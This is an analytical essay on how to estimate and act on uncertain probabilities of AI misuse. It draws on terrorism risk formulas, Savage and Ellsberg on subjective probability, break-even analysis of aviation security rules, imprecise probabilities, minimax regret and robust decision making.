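Ezell and colleagues multiplied the probability of an attack by its chance of success and by the losses if it succeeds. Security analysts call these factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. SaferAI uses a similar four-factor calculation for AI misuse, so objections to the formula matter here too. Cox (2008) raised several in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*.

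The formula leaves out correlations between the factors. For example, there is a 60% chance that the attacker who can test plan B will use it, and specialists put its chance of success at 60%. Multiplying the two by a million deaths gives 360,000 expected deaths from B. The correct figure is 600,000, because he uses B only when he knows it will work.

Cox also objected that risks calculated this way can't simply be added together. For example, a hospital with two power lines might lose power only if both fail. An analyst who scores the lines separately may find that losing either one has no consequences, and adding those scores would give the pair a risk of zero.

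The scores also don't show how best to spend a budget. A port might have 100 expected deaths a year and a railway station 20, but the same money might prevent two deaths at the port or 15 at the station. A government that protected the port first because its risk is higher would then save fewer lives.

Cox also called the three numbers subjective and ambiguous. Brown and Cox later illustrated the ambiguity with an attacker who waits for a day when his chance of success is high enough. If each day's chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, an attacker who insists on at least 50% waits about two days and succeeds 75% of the time, while one who insists on at least 90% waits about ten days and succeeds 95% of the time. Both face the same defences, so the analyst can't give a single value for "the chance that an attack succeeds" without specifying how patient the attacker is.

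Ezell complained that such toy examples did not show that the critics' own methods would work on a real assessment. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula is wrong in practice or by how much. DHS also ranked the agents with a simpler method and reported that 75% to 80% of the priorities came out the same. This is only mildly reassuring, because the two methods could share mistakes about terrorists.

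### Attack probabilities as outputs

The critics proposed replacing the elicited probabilities with models of how the attacker chooses. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) explain in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* that terrorists, unlike natural hazards, can observe a country's vulnerabilities and adapt their plans. Gregory Parnell, who chaired the review committee, outlined a model in which terrorists make decisions and everything they can't control remains a matter of chance. At each decision point in the committee's version, the terrorist takes the option with the highest expected damage, so the analyst doesn't supply a probability for the decision.

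Suppose agent X has a 20% chance of working and would kill 50,000 people if it did, for 10,000 expected deaths. Agent Y has a 60% chance of working and would kill 15,000, for 9,000 expected deaths. The terrorists choose X. The government then buys a vaccine that cuts the deaths from X to 20,000 if it works, which lowers the expected deaths from an attack with X to 4,000. The terrorists switch to Y, so the vaccine has reduced expected deaths only from 10,000 to 9,000. An analyst who assumed a fixed 90% chance that the terrorists would choose X and a 10% chance that they would choose Y would calculate a fall from 9,900 to 4,500. She would conclude that the vaccine saves 5,400 lives per attack instead of 1,000.

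AI developers could make the same mistake. A developer that blocks one kind of request may count the attacks it has prevented on its own model but miss those that people then carry out with another company's model.

DHS objected that these models assume the attacker knows which choices will do the most damage. It argued that the US government had spent a decade modelling biological attacks and still could not always predict their consequences, so terrorists were unlikely to do better. Terrorists' choices depend on the damage they expect, and the department had no data on that. In the illustration, terrorists who overestimate Y by an eighth will choose it from the start, and the vaccine will save nobody. The National Research Council had partly accepted this. It said that its recommendation didn't require anyone to predict what terrorists would do, and that planning for an attacker who exploits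 every weakness would give a conservative estimate of the risk. Such an estimate isn't a forecast, though it may be useful for choosing defences, as other worst-case rules are.

Brown, Carlyle and Wood's *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, an appendix to the review, uses made-up numbers to show that a model of the attacker's choices can also give probabilities between zero and one. The defender buys defences, the attacker sees them and attacks, and the defender then limits the damage using what it bought. On a small budget, the defender's best purchase leaves two serious attacks possible, which would do 8 and 7 units of damage, and allows two responses. The first response removes one unit of damage from either attack, and the second removes two units from the larger attack but nothing from the smaller. If the attacker always made the larger attack, the defender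 would always prepare the second response. The attacker does best by choosing each attack half the time, which leaves an expected damage of 6.5 units.

The two probabilities of 50% are outputs, but they still depend on estimates of damage and of how well each response works. If the specialised response removed three units instead of two, the probability of the larger attack would fall from 50% to 33%. A model of the attacker's choice therefore replaces uncertain judgments about what terrorists will do with uncertain judgments about what they want, what they know and what each attack would achieve. This can still be an improvement, because it is easier to test by experiment how well a medicine works than whether somebody will attack.

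These models also don't estimate whether the chance of an attack this year is 1% or 0.01%, which an AI regulator would want to know. The attack probabilities in Brown, Carlyle and Wood's model have to add up to one, so it assumes that an attack takes place. The committee advised the department to drop the stage that covers how often terrorists attack. The models can therefore help to show only which attack would come next.

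*An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* combines the two methods. The analyst first simulates the attacker's decision to get probabilities of attack, then uses them in the defender's decision. The paper tests this on artificial data because there was no accurate information about terrorists' web browsing or counterterrorism strategies.

### Many attackers instead of one

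Most AI misuse will come from many different people. Thousands of criminals write fraudulent emails, for example, and analysts may be able to forecast the yearly total, as insurers do with burglary.

Brown and Cox invented a record of 2,111 attacks that shows the limits of this reply. Each attacker is either elite or ordinary, but only the attackers know which, and the defender sees only the totals.

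| Attackers | Successful attacks of type A | Successful attacks of type B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Type B is easier for both kinds of attacker, and looks harder in the totals only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attempts. Going by those totals, type A looks about four times as likely to succeed, so the defender strengthens its protection against type A. If everyone then switches to type B and each group keeps its old success rate for that type, the share of attacks that succeed will rise from 29% to 49%. The example is contrived, since it doesn't explain why elite attackers had mostly used the method that worked less often for them. But it shows that a large, accurate record of past attacks may not reveal what attackers will do after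 defences change.

Decisions that people make independently average out over large numbers, but thousands of criminals may respond to the same event, often in the same direction, as when a bank installs a filter or a company releases a more capable model. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a US military system for predicting political crises, in which simple models that relied heavily on what had happened in the previous period came close to the target of 80% accuracy. Yet a model that used only the previous period would miss every conflict that was just starting or just ending. Similarly, an AI regulator can use last year's fraud total as a reasonable first guess for next year's, but a forecast based only on that total would miss any fraud that a new model adds.

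Even so, when there are many attackers, analysts can learn how they respond to a change in defenses. A company might add a safeguard in some countries a few months before others and compare the number of attacks. It would have to count attacks by other methods too, or it would mistake criminals who had switched methods for criminals who had given up. This comparison estimates the attackers' response without assuming that they always make the best choice. Analysts can't use it for an attack that happens once in fifty years.

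### Fixed figures and conditional ones

The argument from intelligent attackers rules out using a fixed probability to judge a defence that could change the attackers' behaviour. It doesn't rule out estimating the probability for a particular set of defences, as Ezell and colleagues proposed. It can be reasonable to believe that there is a 1% chance of an attack this year with the present safeguards and a 0.6% chance with a new filter. But it would be a mistake to get the 0.6% by starting from 1% and subtracting the probability of the attacks that the filter would have blocked, because attackers might respond to the filter by changing their methods.

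But conditional estimates take a lot of work. The department had more than 5,000 probabilities for one biological agent, and could hardly have asked its specialists for a new set for every defence it was considering. An analyst could keep the work manageable by re-estimating only what attackers are likely to change in response to a defence, such as their number and choice of targets.

An estimate goes out of date sooner when attackers learn quickly. Someone who sends fraudulent emails finds out within days which messages work, and can try another version the same afternoon. A ransomware gang learns more slowly, from dozens of break-ins. A lone person planning an epidemic gets almost no feedback, and may not know whether the plan works until trying it. DHS made a similar point about terrorists who can't predict the results of a biological attack. An AI model could weaken this point by giving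 such a person better information about which plans would fail.

For now, adaptation by attackers causes the most trouble for estimates of fraud, where analysts have the best records, and the least for estimates of an engineered epidemic, where they have almost none. Fraud analysts can deal with it by updating their figures often. Analysts of engineered epidemics have too few events to learn from for frequent updates to help, but they also have less reason to fear that an attacker has already changed plans in response to the latest safeguard.

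## Whether every decision already implies a probability

A company with a finished AI model has to release it or hold it back, however little anyone knows about possible attackers. Defenders of numerical estimates argue that the company assumes something about the probability of misuse either way. If it releases the model, it acts as if the chance were low enough to accept, and if it holds the model back, it acts as if the chance were too high. They say the company should therefore state what it has assumed, so that other people can challenge the figure.

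### Beliefs measured by bets

The argument goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 attacked Keynes's view that many probabilities have no numerical value. In his essay *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey proposed to measure how strongly a person believes something by how she would act on it. One of his examples is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks she knows the way but could cross a field to ask. Suppose the wrong road would delay her by an hour, and she would spend at most six minutes asking. Six minutes is a tenth of an hour, so she behaves as if there were a 10% chance that she is wrong.

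The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar theory based on prices. For example, an analyst might be willing to buy or sell, for $1, a ticket that pays $100 if an attack occurs. His method assumes that she has one price for both buying and selling. But she might buy the ticket only for 20 cents or less, sell it only for $5 or more, and refuse every trade in between. No combination of trades at those prices would guarantee her a loss, and the prices fit a range of probabilities from 0.2% to 5%. Some theorists call such a range an imprecise probability.

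### What Savage proved

The American statistician Leonard Savage turned the idea into a theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He treated an option as a list of what would happen in each possible state of the world. For a developer, "release" might mean a large profit if nobody misuses the model and a disaster if somebody does, while "hold back" means no profit either way.

Savage then set conditions on how a person ranks such options, and two of them matter most here. One is that she can compare any two options, preferring one or being indifferent, and that her preferences don't go in a circle. The other, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options have the same result in some state, that result should not affect which of them she prefers. Savage proved that anyone who meets all his conditions chooses as if she had given each state a probability and each result a value,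 and picked the option with the highest expected value. He also proved that only one set of probabilities fits her rankings.

The theorem shows less than the defenders' slogan suggests. It derives a person's probabilities from her rankings of every conceivable pair of options, including many that nobody will ever offer her, and a decision to release one model gives only one of those rankings. The resulting probabilities also need not be accurate. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up his psychological reading of these probabilities and treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility. On that reading, "the company acts as if the chance were 1%" doesn't tell us what anyone there believes.

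Critics can also reject the condition that a decision-maker can rank any two options. Suppose a safety team can't decide whether to let anyone download a model or to keep it on the company's own servers. If the team were exactly indifferent, an extra $10,000 in revenue from one option should make it prefer that option. If the extra money makes no difference, the team is not indifferent and hasn't ranked the options. Defenders reply that the team still has to choose one of them. It does, but if it picks one only because a deadline has arrived, it may have no view of the probability for the choice to reveal.

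### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) challenged the theory with bets that people can easily rank. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | One third |
| 2 | Black | Anything from zero to two thirds |
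| 3 | Red or yellow | Anything from one third to certainty |
| 4 | Black or yellow | Two thirds |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. The first preference suggests that they think black is less likely than red, which has a probability of one third. Bets 3 and 4 both win on yellow, but bet 3 also wins on red and bet 4 also wins on black. Preferring bet 4 therefore suggests that they think black is more likely than red. No single probability for black fits both choices. Ellsberg concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even roughly.

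Many defenders of Savage's theory call the choices a mistake because they violate the sure-thing principle. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued this with a coin toss. One player takes bet 1 if the coin lands heads and bet 4 if it lands tails, which are the two popular bets. Another takes bet 2 on heads and bet 3 on tails. Each player has a 50% chance of winning, whatever colour comes out of the urn. Someone who prefers both popular bets should presumably prefer the first player's position, yet the two positions are equally good.

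Ellsberg considered the behaviour "deliberate and orderly". He thought people who choose this way act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates. An extreme version is to judge each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. By that rule, bet 1 (one third) beats bet 2 (zero), and bet 4 (two thirds) beats bet 3 (one third). Raiffa's coin doesn't refute this rule, because the toss removes the uncertainty that the cautious player dislikes, and she has no coin when she chooses between bets 1 and 2.

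The choices may be less common than their fame suggests. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve tested a similar urn in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion* and found that aversion to unknown chances was only a secondary phenomenon. But the defenders claim that every decision implies a probability, so even a minority of careful people who choose this way is a problem for that claim.

A company might well be cautious in this way. Suppose specialists put the yearly chance of an attack between 0.1% and 5%. The company plans for 5% when it buys safeguards, but assumes 0.1% when someone offers it a share in a business that will make money only if the attack happens. It is being careful in both cases, and no one has given it a good reason to settle on a number in between, though Savage would call its choices inconsistent.

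### The break-even probability

Even someone who accepts all of Savage's conditions can't read a probability off a single decision. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* a year and removes a share *e* of the yearly chance *p* of an attack that would cause a loss *L*. The expected loss is *pL* without the safeguard and (1 − *e*)*pL* with it, so the safeguard saves *epL* a year. It is worth buying if that saving is at least *C*, which means that

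*p* ≥ *C* / (*eL*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. For a safeguard that costs $5 billion a year and halves the chance of a $10 trillion loss, this probability is $5 billion ÷ (0.5 × $10 trillion), or 0.1% a year.

If an AI developer that cares only about expected loss buys this safeguard, it puts the chance of an attack at 0.1% or more, which could mean 0.2% or 20%. If it refuses, it puts the chance at 0.1% or less, which could mean 0.05% or one in a billion. The decision implies only a bound on the probability, and that bound also depends on *e* and *L*. If attackers would simply switch to another company's model, so that the safeguard removed only 5% of the chance, the break-even probability would be 1%. A developer that refuses might therefore think an attack is as likely as its critics do, but expect the safeguard to reduce that chance by less.

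A series of decisions can narrow the bounds. If the developer would pay $5 billion for the safeguard but not $20 billion, those choices imply a probability between 0.1% and 0.4%, and a further choice at $10 billion would narrow the range again. With enough such choices, an observer could get close to a single number. But real companies seldom face the same purchase at several prices. They buy different safeguards, against different attacks, in different years, so each decision may concern a different probability. The decisions may also be inconsistent with one another.

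### Cockpit barriers and air marshals

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, calculated break-even probabilities for hijackers flying an airliner into a building, as on September 11. One measure they examined was a lightweight barrier that blocks the way to the cockpit whenever the cockpit door opens in flight. Fitting these barriers to all US airliners would cost about $13.5 million a year.

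To estimate the benefit, Stewart and Mueller multiplied the chances that a plot gets past each existing defence. They assumed that each of 11 checks before boarding stops 10% of plots, passengers stop 5%, the crew 10%, law enforcement officers on board 1%, and the hardened cockpit door 75%. Together these stop 93%. Adding a barrier as effective as the door would raise the total to 98%, a gain of 5 percentage points. They put the loss from a successful attack at $50 billion, so barriers costing $13.5 million a year break even if the yearly chance of a plot is $13.5 million ÷ (0.05 × $50 billion), or about 0.5%.

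That 0.5% is the chance of a plot that would succeed if there were no defences, since the gain of 5 points is a share of all plots. An analyst could instead count only the hijackers who get past every other defence. The barrier would stop 75% of those, and the break-even probability would be about 0.04% a year. Both figures describe the same purchase, so anyone comparing a break-even figure with an estimate of the threat has to check that the two measure the same thing.

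Armed air marshals did much worse. They cost $1.2 billion a year. Stewart and Mueller assumed that marshals would be on 10% of hijacked flights and stop every hijacking on those flights. This adds about 0.6 of a percentage point, which the pair rounded up to 1. Marshals break even at 2.4 attacks a year with the rounded figure, or four with the unrounded one. Letting trained pilots carry guns costs $22 million a year and breaks even at about 2%.

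The US government was paying for the marshals, while the barriers were not on the list of security measures kept by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers. If each decision revealed a belief about the same attack, the government would have believed that the rate was above 2.4 attacks a year and also below 0.5% a year. The conflict remains across all the losses and risk reductions that Stewart and Mueller tried, because the barriers never needed an attack probability above 4.5% a year to justify their cost, while the marshals always needed at least 30%.

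This comparison is also the best argument for break-even analysis, because it shows, without estimating how likely an attack is, that barriers are the better purchase. But the comparison depends on assumptions about how attackers respond. If hijackers who gave up on cockpits bombed trains instead, the barriers would prevent less harm than the calculation suggests. Stewart and Mueller answer that many terrorists are poor planners who adapt badly.

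### One budget, two break-even figures

The same two researchers applied the method to all US domestic counterterrorism, on which annual spending had risen by about $75 billion since 2001. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, found that the increase would have to protect against 1,667 attacks a year like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010, when a car bomb failed to go off, to justify its cost. They assumed a loss of $100 million per attack and a 45% cut in risk, according to Crikey's *How do you measure the effectiveness of spending*, an Australian news article. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, assumed $500 million and 50% for attacks of that type, which lowered the figure to 300.

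Their conclusion still held after the change, since 300 such attacks a year is still implausible. They counted 54 cases of Islamist terrorists who planned or committed violence in the United States in the twelve years after September 11, with 19 people killed. But the result is less clear for rare, very large attacks. The FBI was spending about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If that cut the risk by 90%, the spending would be justified if an attack on the scale of September 11 would otherwise happen once every 60 years, or with a probability of 1.7% a year. Mueller and Stewart accept that some readers will find that plausible, while others will think September 11 was an aberration. We can't tell who is right from a record that contains one such attack, so the calculation doesn't resolve the original disagreement about probability for the largest attacks.

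### Break-even analysis in security rules

US agencies use this method when they can't put a figure on the benefits of a rule. White House guidance directs them to work out how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) quotes this guidance and points out that the method doesn't in itself address the link between a rule and its expected benefits. Anyone using the formula therefore still has to supply a value for *e*.

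For example, TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), the rule that authorised airport body scanners, puts their cost at about $205 million a year. The agency calculated that the scanners would break even if they averted one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years, depending on the size of the aircraft. Those figures imply direct losses of roughly $1.1 billion to $4.8 billion per attack. The break-even rate is for attacks averted, so if scanners stopped only half of all attempts, attempts would have to be twice as frequent for the scanners to break even.

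Some opponents of the scanners cited a study that put the break-even point at more than one averted attack every two years. A break-even calculation doesn't use an estimate of how often terrorists will attack, so the difference must come from the costs, the losses or the method. The public can check a cost estimate more easily than an estimate of terrorists' intentions. But TSA never said how often it expected scanners to avert an attack, and it even quoted two scholars who thought it "ridiculous" to attach "necessarily arbitrary numbers" to the chance of being harmed by a terrorist.

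TSA used the method again in 2024, when it proposed cybersecurity rules for pipelines and railways. The freight rail rules would cost $98 million a year and break even if they averted one $10 billion incident every 102 years, or one $1 billion incident every ten years. The agency thought the benefits of the whole proposal were likely to justify its cost, about $308 million a year. That judgement implies a minimum for the expected losses the rules would prevent, but either many small incidents or a few enormous ones could add up to that minimum.

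### Motives that blur the inference

All these inferences assume that the decision-maker weighed expected losses, but agencies often act for other reasons. TSA had used body scanners since 2008 and wrote the rule because a court ordered it to seek public comment. It also cited its duties under laws passed by Congress. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, wrote in a review that the agency's analysis of the proposed rule read like an attempt to justify a decision it had already made. If that is right, the decision to use scanners is weak evidence of what anyone at TSA thought the chance of an attack was.

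Officials may also want to avoid a disaster more than its expected cost would justify. Mueller and Stewart think governments should be roughly neutral about risk, and they describe US homeland security decisions as "exceedingly risk averse". An observer who inferred a probability from such decisions without allowing for risk aversion would get a higher number than the officials had in mind.

An AI company's incentives can bias the inference in the other direction, because the company doesn't pay for most of the harm. Suppose a company worth $500 billion considers the $5 billion safeguard. It can't lose more than it is worth, so for its shareholders *L* is $500 billion instead of $10 trillion, and the break-even probability rises from 0.1% to 2%. If the company refuses the safeguard, an outsider who used the full loss would conclude that the company puts the chance of an attack below 0.1%,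 when it might believe the chance is 1.5%. Another company might think the chance negligible and still buy the safeguard because a large customer insists on it.

A company therefore tells outsiders more by publishing its reasoning than by leaving them to infer a probability from its conduct. Without giving a point probability, it can state the cost of the safeguard, the loss it wants to prevent and the proportion by which it expects the safeguard to reduce the probability of that loss. It can then explain why it thinks the probability is above or below the break-even figure. Critics can dispute any of these. For an epidemic started by a lone attacker, though, the evidence may not show whether the probability is above or below that figure. The company would still have to decide whether to buy the safeguard, so its decision wouldn't show that it knew which was true.

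## Ranges and decision rules that do without a single number

An analyst who can't tell whether the chance of an attack is above or below a break-even figure may still know enough to rule some figures out. She might say that the yearly chance is between 0.1% and 5%, and decline to pick a number within that range. The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory of such ranges in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Strictly, an imprecise probability is a set of probabilities, though an analyst often reports only the lowest and the highest.

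The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set of probabilities to a committee. Each member holds an exact probability that fits the evidence, and the analyst believes whatever all the members agree on. If one member says 0.1% and another says 5%, she has no view on which is right. But if every member expects a new filter to lower the chance of misuse, she expects that too.

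### Getting a range and revising it

An analyst can get a range by comparing someone's buying and selling prices for a bet, or by asking several specialists and keeping all their answers instead of averaging them. Suppose one specialist gives each of two steps in an attack a one-in-three chance, another gives each a two-in-three chance, and both think the steps are independent. Averaging their figures for each step gives 50% per step and 25% for the attack, while averaging their figures for the whole attack gives 28%. Keeping both answers gives a range of 11% to 44%, and the analyst doesn't have to choose which figures to average.

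A range can also come from exact figures. Suppose tests show that 60% of novices can complete one step and 70% can complete another, but nobody has tested the same people on both. If everyone who fails one step can complete the other, only 30% can complete both. If everyone who can complete the first step can also complete the second, 60% can. An analyst who multiplies the two figures and reports 42% has assumed that the skills are unrelated.

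To revise a range, the analyst updates each committee member's estimate separately and takes the new lowest and highest. Suppose police find a group buying suspicious equipment, and everyone agrees that this is ten times as likely in a year with an attack as in a year without one. The member at 0.1% moves to 1%, and the member at 5% moves to about 34%. Everyone is now more worried, but they disagree nearly as much as before.

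Ranges narrow more reliably when analysts can count cases. In a formula that Walley published in 1996, the analyst adds a few imaginary cases to the record, often two, and counts them all as failures to get the lower end of the range and all as successes to get the upper end. If 30 of 1,000 fraudulent emails succeed, the range is 3.0% to 3.2%. If three of ten attempts to shut down a hospital succeed, it is 25% to 42%. With no attempts on record, it is zero to 100%. New cases can narrow this last range because the formula limits how stubborn the committee members are. If the committee includes people whom no evidence would move, a range of zero to 100% never narrows, a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls belief inertia.

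Some information widens the range whatever it says. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a gang has stolen a model at exactly 50%, and an informant tells her that it has. He either always tells the truth or always lies, and she has no idea which. Committee members who trust him move towards 100% and those who think he is lying move towards zero, so her range becomes zero to 100%. The same would happen if he said the gang had not stolen it. The philosopher Roger White regards this effect, known as dilation, as a defect in the theory. Its defenders reply that no member of the committee has reasoned badly. An analyst with a single probability avoids dilation only by assuming an exact chance that the informant is honest.

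### Two rules and two ways to release a model

A regulator that has only a range of probabilities still needs a rule for choosing between options. Suppose it has to decide how a company may release a model. Full release would let anyone download the model and would be worth $400 million a year to the public. Restricted release would keep the model on the company's own servers, with requests screened, and would be worth $100 million a year but prevent 80% of attacks. An attack would cost $10 billion, and its yearly chance under full release is between 0.1% and 5%. An option's regret is how far its expected value falls below that of the best option at the same probability. All values in the table are in millions of dollars a year.

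| Chance of attack under full release | Value of full release | Value of restricted release | Regret from full release | Regret from restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 390 | 98 | 0 | 292 |
| 1% | 300 | 80 | 0 | 220 |
| 5% | −100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A regulator that follows the worst-case rule compares the lowest expected value of each option. Full release could be worth as little as −$100 million and restricted release as little as zero, so the regulator restricts the model.

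In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this rule the kind of foundation Savage had given ordinary expected value. They weakened one of the usual conditions on preferences and added another, uncertainty aversion, which requires that someone who finds two options equally good like a random mixture of them at least as much. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow both have unknown chances, but tossing a coin to choose between them gives a known one-in-three chance of winning. They proved that anyone who meets all their conditions chooses as if she had a set of probabilities and ranked each option by its lowest expected value within that set. Cautious choices can therefore follow a consistent rule, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that the set fits the evidence.

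Under the other rule, minimax regret, the regulator compares how much worse each option could turn out than the alternative and picks the one with the smallest maximum gap. Full release could turn out up to $100 million worse, and restricted release up to $292 million worse, so the regulator allows full release. The two rules give opposite answers because restricted release protects against a loss of $100 million at one end of the range but gives up nearly three times as much at the other.

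Restricted release becomes the better option once the chance of attack exceeds 3.75%. The worst-case rule here depends only on whether the top of the range is above that figure. Minimax regret depends on whether the midpoint is above it, because there are only two options and the value of each changes in a straight line with the chance of attack. The midpoint is 2.55%, so a regulator that minimises regret makes the same choice as one that believes the chance is 2.55%, and still relies, in effect, on a single number.

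Adding an option that nobody chooses can also change the decision under minimax regret. Suppose the company adds a proposal to sell the model only to security firms, which would lose $200 million if the chance of attack were 0.1% but make $250 million if it were 5%. Full release could now turn out up to $350 million worse than the best option, while the most that restricted release could fall short is still $292 million. The regulator would switch to restricted release, even though it would reject the new proposal. A company that draws up the list of options could therefore influence the decision through what it includes.

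### Options that hold up across many futures

In the example, the share of attacks that restricted release would prevent is also uncertain. It might be only 20% instead of 80% if attackers could turn to another company's model. At the highest chance of attack in the range, restricted release would then be worth −$300 million, so even the worst-case rule would favour full release.

Robust decision making, a method that Lempert and others at RAND developed, deals with several such uncertainties at once. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) says the method aims to improve decisions, not predictions. An analyst might combine 20 possible probabilities of attack, ten levels of effectiveness for the restrictions and five sizes of loss to make 1,000 possible futures. She calculates how each option would do in every future and looks for what the bad cases have in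 common. If an attack would cause a loss of $10 billion, restricted release is the worse option whenever it lowers the chance of attack by less than three percentage points. The regulator's advisers can then argue about that condition instead of every figure in the model.

The analyst also uses the bad cases to design better options. For example, the company might give full access only to customers who prove their identity. If that were worth $300 million a year and prevented 60% of attacks, its expected value would be between $100 million and $296 million across the original range, and both rules would favour it. Even if it prevented only 20% of attacks, at the top of the range it would be no worse than full release. In practice, there may be no such compromise, for example when a company must decide whether to publish a model it can never take back.

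RAND researchers have applied this approach to a policy on deliberate attacks. Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the government shares insurers' losses from terrorism. *Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance* (Dixon, Lempert and colleagues, 2007) compared keeping the law with ending or extending it. According to Insurance Journal's *RAND Study Finds Taxpayers, Policyholders Benefit from Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2007), the final study also considered making insurers cover nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. This requirement worked best if the government also started paying at a lower level of losses and gave insurers more assurance that they would owe nothing above the law's $100 billion cap, a combination Lempert called "a robust strategy".

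The researchers could state some results without saying how likely an attack was. Insurance Journal reported that the existing law typically saved taxpayers money for conventional attacks with losses under $40 billion, because the government would otherwise pay more compensation to people without insurance. But insurance mainly changes who pays after an attack, while a decision about releasing a model can change who attacks and how. An analyst would therefore have to include attackers' responses in the futures being compared.

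Analysts using robust decision making can also assume probabilities without noticing. If an option fails in 50 of the 1,000 futures, calling that a 5% risk assumes that all the futures are equally likely. The analyst could double the number of failures just by including more futures with a high chance of attack. Somebody also has to decide how bad a result the public should tolerate.

### Belief and plausibility

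Lohn wants experts to report more than one number instead of a range of probabilities. He takes his terms from a theory of evidence that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence for an event, and "plausibility" is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. For his die with three hidden sides, the belief in rolling a star is one in six, the probability one in three and the plausibility four in six.

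An expert using this method divides 100% between evidence for the event, evidence against it and ignorance. For the die, the shares are one sixth, two sixths and three sixths. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and divides the evidence for the event by the total evidence. Very different probabilities can therefore go with the same belief. He shows this with the sceptics and the "concerned" group, whose estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2100 differed 250-fold. Their views could look like this:

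| Group | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

On these figures, the groups would agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much they don't know. The 25% would rest on almost no evidence for or against catastrophe. However, nobody asked the groups for these figures, and Lohn thinks the reasons they gave suggest their beliefs did differ.

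His method can give very different results depending on how analysts interpret and combine several experts' judgments. He imagines one expert who is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another who is 20% certain. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the experts' combined belief is 32%. If those percentages represent evidence against a catastrophe, the result depends on how the analyst handles the conflict between the experts. Dempster's rule leaves out the conflict and scales up what remains, which gives a belief of 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. These calculations all assume the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same reports, Lohn suggests a method closer to averaging, which would give about 17%. An analyst could therefore report anything from 3% to 32% from the same two judgments.

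Lohn calls this an important shortcoming and accepts that some combinations give paradoxical results. He also concedes that belief and plausibility are as hard to get from experts as probabilities, and that experts have had less practice with them. His main argument for using belief and plausibility is that they communicate uncertainty better.

He writes about AI catastrophe in general, but a regulator could also use his questions to find out whether a 0.1% chance of an AI-assisted epidemic rests on strong evidence or on hardly any. The regulator would still have to decide what to do. An unprecedented attack can have a belief near zero and a plausibility near 100%, and a regulator that acted on plausibility alone would restrict almost everything.

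### Are the ends of a range any less arbitrary?

Critics of ranges ask why the top should be 5% and not 4% or 6%. If the evidence is too weak to support one exact number, it would be odd for it to support two. One reply is that the ends needn't be exact. Walley thought most models that use ranges describe a person's beliefs incompletely, so an analyst who says "at most 5%" may only mean that she is prepared to defend that limit.

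A regulator may also not need to know the exact ends of the range. In the release example, the worst-case rule leads to the same decision whether the top of the range is 4%, 5% or 6%, because all three are above the break-even figure of 3.75%. At 3%, it leads to the opposite decision. The objection therefore seldom matters for phishing, but it does matter for an attack that shuts down a hospital system, where specialists could easily put the top of the range above or below the break-even figure.

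### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010) argued in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that perfectly rational people never have imprecise probabilities. He imagined someone who puts the chance of an event between 10% and 80% and knows she will be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A costs her $10 if the event happens and pays her $15 if it doesn't. Bet B pays her $15 if the event happens and costs her $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

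Anyone with a single probability takes at least one bet, because A has a positive expected value below 60% and B has one above 40%. But for someone with a range of 10% to 80%, A's expected value runs from −$5 to $12.50 and B's from −$7.50 to $10. Many rules for imprecise probabilities would let her refuse each bet, and so both, even though taking both is certain to leave her better off.

Elga considered several ways for the bettor to avoid this. She could bet as if the probability were 45%, the midpoint of her range, but then the range no longer affects her choices. She could narrow her range after refusing A so that B becomes attractive, but refusing a bet gives her no new evidence about the event. Or she could plan to take B if she refuses A. Elga objected that if she cares only about money, B has the same consequences for her whether or not she was offered A, so she isn't obliged to take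 B just because she refused A.

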